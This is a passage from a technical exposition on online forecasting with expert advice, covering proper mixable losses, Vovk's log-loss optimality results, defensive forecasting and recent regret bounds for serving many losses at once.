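A learner can still serve several losses if they are all proper as well as mixable. Let $\ell$ be a proper, $\eta$-mixable loss for outcomes 0 and 1, and let $p$ and $q$ be two forecasts of the probability of a 1. Write

$$r(x) = e^{\eta\,(\ell(p,x) - \ell(q,x))}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad p\, r(1) + (1-p)\, r(0) \;\le\; 1.$$

This is the stochastic mixability condition from the previous section, for outcomes whose true probability is $p$. Under log loss with $\eta = 1$, the two terms are $q$ and $1-q$, which sum to exactly 1.

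Chernov and colleagues prove the inequality by contradiction. Suppose the left-hand side were $1+\delta$ with $\delta > 0$. Give $p$ the weight $1-\varepsilon$ and $q$ the weight $\varepsilon$. The mix loss is then

$$\ell(p,x) - \frac1\eta \ln\big(1 + \varepsilon\,(r(x) - 1)\big),$$

and by mixability some prediction does at least as well for both outcomes. If the probability of a 1 is $p$ and $\varepsilon$ is small, this prediction has an expected loss about $\varepsilon\delta/\eta$ lower than that of $p$. But a proper loss allows no prediction to beat $p$ in that case.

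### Optimal under log loss, optimal under the rest

The inequality links success under $\ell$ to success under log loss. Suppose forecaster F announces $p$ and a rival G announces $q$. Build a third forecaster who gives outcome 1 the probability $p\,r(1)$ and outcome 0 the probability $(1-p)\,r(0)$. These add up to at most 1, and any remainder can go to either outcome. Over any number of rounds,

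$$\text{third forecaster's log loss} \;\le\; \text{F's log loss} - \eta\,\big(\text{F's loss} - \text{G's loss}\big),$$

where the losses in brackets are totals under $\ell$. For example, if F forecasts 0.5 and G forecasts 0.8 under squared error, the third forecaster gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.761 and outcome 0 a probability of 0.229. If a 1 occurs, G's squared error is 0.21 below F's, and the third forecaster's log loss is 0.42 below F's. So if anyone can beat F by a wide margin under $\ell$, someone can also beat F under log loss.

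*The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (Vovk, 2015) uses a geometric version of this argument to compare F with every computer program at once. The benchmark is predictive complexity, roughly the total loss of an ideal strategy with infinite computing time. For a computable loss, this benchmark exists exactly when the loss is mixable. F is optimal for an infinite data sequence if its total loss never exceeds the benchmark by more than some constant. Under log loss without side information, F is optimal for exactly the sequences that are random in Martin-Löf's sense, meaning that they pass every effective statistical test of F's probabilities.

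Vovk proved that a forecaster that is optimal for a sequence under log loss is also optimal for it under every computable proper mixable loss. Properness matters because it fixes what a forecast means. Without it, a loss could score a forecast of 0.5 as if it were 0.25.

The converse fails, because a forecaster can be optimal under squared error but not under log loss. Let every outcome be 0, and let F forecast a 1 with probability $(t+1)^{-0.6}$ in round $t$. F's total squared error stays below 4.6 however many rounds are played, so F is optimal under squared error. Its log loss grows like $2.5\,T^{0.4}$ and reaches about 630 after a million rounds, although a program that always forecasts 0 has zero log loss. When the outcome is 0, a forecast of 0.001 has a squared error of only 0.000001 but a log loss of about 0.001.

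For smooth losses, the curvature of the Bayes risk can show whether a mixable loss is as selective as log loss. Let $w(q)$ be minus the second derivative of the Bayes risk. For a mixable loss, $q(1-q)\,w(q)$ is bounded above. If it is also bounded below by a positive constant, the loss is as selective as log loss. Under squared error, the product falls to zero as $q$ approaches 0 or 1. The difference in selectivity between squared error and log loss disappears if forecasts must lie between 1% and 99%.

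None of this gives a regret bound for a finite number of rounds. Write $D$ for the amount by which F's total loss exceeds the benchmark. The theorem rests on the inequality

$$D_{\log} \;\ge\; \eta\, D_{\ell} - c,$$

and the proof puts no number on $c$. Vovk writes $c$ as if it depended only on the loss, but his proof gives a separate constant for each forecaster, and no single constant would do. A program that has the first $n$ flips of a fair coin stored in it beats the benchmark on them by about $0.69n$ under log loss and $0.25n$ under squared error. With $\eta = 2$, the inequality then requires $-0.69n \ge -0.5n - c$, so $c$ must grow with $n$. The theorem itself survives, since it concerns one forecaster at a time.

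The benchmark is also not computable, and it is much more demanding than a pool of $N$ experts. In the example with the overconfident expert A, the Bayesian mixture had a small log-loss regret against the pool. But if A is a computer program, the mixture was still far from optimal, because another program could forecast 0.5 in the first round and copy A afterwards, for a total log loss of $\ln 2$. Low log-loss regret against a few experts is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply.

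### Experts with their own losses

Chernov and Vovk obtained finite bounds by building the different losses into the learner's method. In their setting each expert $e$ comes with its own proper loss $\ell_e$, which is $\eta_e$-mixable, and uses it to score both itself and the learner. There is no longer a best expert, because the scores are on different scales, but the learner can try to keep its regret small in every expert's eyes. For outcomes 0 and 1, they proved that it can guarantee

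$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_e(p_t, x_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_e(p_t^e, x_t) + \frac{\ln N}{\eta_e} \qquad \text{for every expert } e.$$

This is the same bound as when all the experts share one loss.

The method is defensive forecasting. For each expert the learner keeps a number $Q_e$, which starts at 1 and always equals $\exp(\eta_e \times \text{regret against } e \text{ so far})$. One round goes as follows:

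1. The experts announce their forecasts $p^e$.
2. For each forecast $p$ that the learner might make and each outcome $x$, the learner can calculate what the average of the numbers $Q_e$ would become:
$$Q(p, x) = \frac1N \sum_e Q_e\, e^{\eta_e(\ell_e(p,x) - \ell_e(p^e,x))}.$$
3. If forecasting 0 would not raise the average even if a 1 occurred, the learner forecasts 0. If forecasting 1 would not raise it even if a 0 occurred, the learner forecasts 1. Otherwise it searches for a $p$ with $Q(p,0) = Q(p,1)$, for instance by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecasts that.
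4. After the outcome, the learner updates every $Q_e$.

The average can never grow. Let $Q$ be its value before the round. The inequality for proper mixable losses holds for each expert separately, and averaging it over the experts gives

$$p\,Q(p,1) + (1-p)\,Q(p,0) \;\le\; Q \qquad \text{for every } p.$$

At $p = 0$ this means $Q(0,0) \le Q$, and at $p = 1$ it means $Q(1,1) \le Q$. If neither extreme forecast is safe, then $Q(p,1) - Q(p,0)$ is positive at $p=0$ and negative at $p=1$. The losses are continuous, so the difference is zero for some $p$ between 0 and 1. At that $p$, $Q(p,0)$ and $Q(p,1)$ both equal their weighted average, which is at most $Q$.

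Because the average starts at 1, it stays at or below 1, so no single $Q_e$ can exceed $N$. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

The name comes from a betting game. Each $Q_e$ is the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against the learner's probabilities, and the learner chooses a forecast at which the gamblers together cannot gain. When all the experts use log loss, the method reduces to Bayes' rule. Vovk's earlier paper *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) also allows an expert's advice to be a continuous function of the forecast the learner is about to make.

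To bound its regret to each of $N$ experts under each of $M$ losses, the learner makes $M$ copies of each expert, one per loss. The regret under a loss with constant $\eta$ is then at most $(\ln MN)/\eta$. With ten experts, the bounds are 3.00 for log loss and 1.50 for squared error if the learner serves both, compared with 2.30 and 1.15 if it serves only one. In the opening example, defensive forecasting for both losses gives the following forecasts.

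| Round | For log loss only | For squared error only | For both | Average of the $Q_e$ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.691 | 0.721 | 0.986 |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.337 | 0.274 | 0.978 |

The method needs proper losses. Suppose expert A always forecasts 0.9 and uses log loss. Expert B always forecasts 0.1 and uses the log loss with swapped probabilities from the section on mixability, which is 1-mixable but not proper. If every outcome is 1, each expert loses 0.105 per round. A learner that forecasts $p$ loses $-\ln p$ under A's loss and $-\ln(1-p)$ under B's. These add up to at least 1.386, so the learner's regret against one of the experts grows by at least 0.58 per round on average.

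### All bounded proper losses

The bound $(\ln MN)/\eta$ requires a list of losses, and it grows without limit as the list gets longer. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, asked in October 2026 what a learner can guarantee for an infinite class of losses at once. Their results are for two outcomes, and the main ones are these, with logarithmic factors in $T$ left out:

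| Losses the learner must serve | Regret under a loss with constant $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| $M$ proper mixable losses | $(\ln MN)/\eta$, up to a constant factor |
| All proper mixable losses | $T^{1/3}(\ln N)^{2/3}/\eta$ |
| All bounded proper losses | at least $T/12$, even with two experts |

The first row is essentially Chernov and Vovk's bound. The other two use a simple family of losses. Each loss in the family describes someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least $v$. They lose $v$ if they carry it on a dry day, $1-v$ if they leave it at home on a wet day, and nothing otherwise. This threshold loss is proper but not mixable, since it jumps at $v$.

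The jumps make linear regret unavoidable. An opponent starts with the interval from 1/3 to 5/12 and makes the first expert forecast its midpoint, 0.375. The outcome is a fair coin flip. The opponent then moves to the lower half of the interval if the outcome was 1 and the upper half if it was 0, and the expert forecasts the new midpoint in the next round. Every threshold left in the final interval is below every forecast that preceded a 1 and above every forecast that preceded a 0, so the expert has lost nothing under any of these thresholds, even though the outcomes were random.

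If this were the only expert, the learner could copy it. A second expert therefore always forecasts 1/4 more than the first, and the opponent may score all forecasts with a threshold 1/4 higher. The learner cannot tell which threshold will count. If it forecasts at least 1/2, it loses at least 1/3 under the lower threshold when the outcome is 0. If it forecasts less than 1/2, it loses at least 1/3 under the higher threshold when the outcome is 1. When both thresholds are equally likely and so are both outcomes, the learner's expected loss is at least $\frac12 \times \frac12 \times \frac13 = \frac1{12}$ per round, while one of the experts loses nothing.

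The opponent's trick needs experts whose forecasts can move to ever finer midpoints. When the experts use only finitely many forecast values, Okoroafor (2026) obtained regret of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, up to logarithms, for all bounded proper losses in *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses*.

The problem is easier still when each expert always gives the same forecast, even if there is an expert for every probability. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed a single forecaster for this case. Its regret grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for every bounded proper loss and like $\ln T$ for every smooth one. With two outcomes, it can forecast the past frequency of ones plus random noise of size about $1/\sqrt t$. The noise protects users whose threshold is close to that frequency, and it adds only about $\ln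 T$ to the total expected squared error.

### All mixable proper losses

Mixable losses rule out the jumps. Liu and colleagues write each proper mixable loss as a weighted combination of threshold losses, plus a term that does not depend on the forecast. The weight at threshold $v$ is the curvature $w(v)$, and $\eta$-mixability means it is at most $1/(\eta\, v(1-v))$. A mixable loss therefore cannot concentrate its weight on one threshold.

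Their learner keeps a weight for every pair of an expert and a threshold. Suppose the learner forecasts $p$ and the expert forecasts $q$. Their threshold losses differ only if $v$ lies between the two, and then the learner's loss minus the expert's is

$$\pm(x - p) \;-\; |v - p|.$$

The sign is plus if $q > p$ and minus if $q < p$. The learner controls the first part much as in defensive forecasting, by choosing $p$ so that a weighted sum of exponentials can barely grow. The second part is a gain for the learner because, if the true probability is $p$, a threshold between $p$ and $q$ makes the expert choose the wrong action.

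This gain makes the fast rate possible. Let $\gamma$ be the learning rate, which sets how quickly the weights change. Exponential weights over the pairs adds a one-time regret of order $(\ln N)/\gamma$, plus about $\gamma$ per round at each threshold between $p$ and $q$. Without the gain, the total would be of order $(\ln N)/\gamma + \gamma T$, which leads to $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. With it, only thresholds within $\gamma$ of $p$ still add net regret. Each of these adds at most $\gamma$, and they span a width of $\gamma$, so each round adds only about $\gamma^2$. The total is then of order $(\ln N)/\gamma + \gamma^2 T$, and choosing $\gamma \approx ((\ln N)/T)^{1/3}$ gives $T^{1/3}(\ln N)^{2/3}$.

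Near 0 and 1, the curvature of a mixable loss can grow without limit, as it does for log loss. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the cost term by $p(1-p)$, which narrows the band at the ends just enough to compensate. They also start with more weight on thresholds near the ends. This multiplies the bound by $(\ln T)^{2/3}$, which is not negligible in practice. With ten experts, a million rounds and $\eta = 1$, the bound is about 1,000, ignoring its constant, compared with about 1,500 for $\sqrt{T \ln N}$.

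Okoroafor independently reached the rate $T^{1/3}(\ln N)^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for the smaller class of convex proper losses whose slope never exceeds 1. His guarantee is stronger in another respect, because it holds even when the comparison uses a different expert for each value the learner announces.

### Why the regret must grow like $T^{1/3}$

Any single mixable loss allows constant regret, so the growth comes entirely from not knowing the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable with an opponent who chooses the loss after seeing the outcomes:

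1. The opponent divides the game into $K$ phases of about $T/K$ rounds. In phase $j$ the outcomes are flips of a coin with probability $v_j$ of a 1. The values $v_j$ lie between 0.45 and 0.55, at a distance of $1/(10K)$ from one another.
2. One expert forecasts slightly above $v_j$ and the other slightly below, by an amount $h$ of order $\sqrt{K/T}$.
3. In each phase luck produces too many ones or too many zeros. This favours one of the experts by an amount of order 1.
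4. The opponent picks a loss that is curved only around those $v_j$ where luck favoured the upper expert, or only around those where it favoured the lower expert. The other phases then do not count.

Because the loss is not fixed in advance, the opponent keeps only an expert's lucky phases, which the unlucky ones would otherwise largely cancel. The learner cannot prepare for this, because the two candidate losses always add up to the same proper loss, and the best forecast for that sum is $v_j$. The learner's regrets under the two losses therefore add up to at least a constant times $K$.

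More phases mean more regret, but the curved regions must not overlap. Their width of about $\sqrt{K/T}$ must stay below their spacing of about $1/K$, so the number of phases $K$ can be at most of order $T^{1/3}$. This establishes the regret's growth rate but gives little information about its size in practice. For $\eta = 1$ and a million rounds, the proof guarantees a regret of only 0.2.

A learner can avoid the slower rate for the few losses it cares about most. Liu and colleagues add the sums of exponentials for three groups: a finite list of mixable losses, all mixable proper losses, and a finite list of bounded losses. They choose each forecast, which is now randomized, to control the total. The expected regret stays constant for the first list, of order $T^{1/3}$ up to logarithms for every other mixable proper loss, and of order $\sqrt T$ for the bounded losses. With ten experts and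 a first list of log loss and squared error, their proof bounds the regret by 6.1 under log loss and 3.1 under squared error, about twice the bounds for defensive forecasting with those two losses alone.
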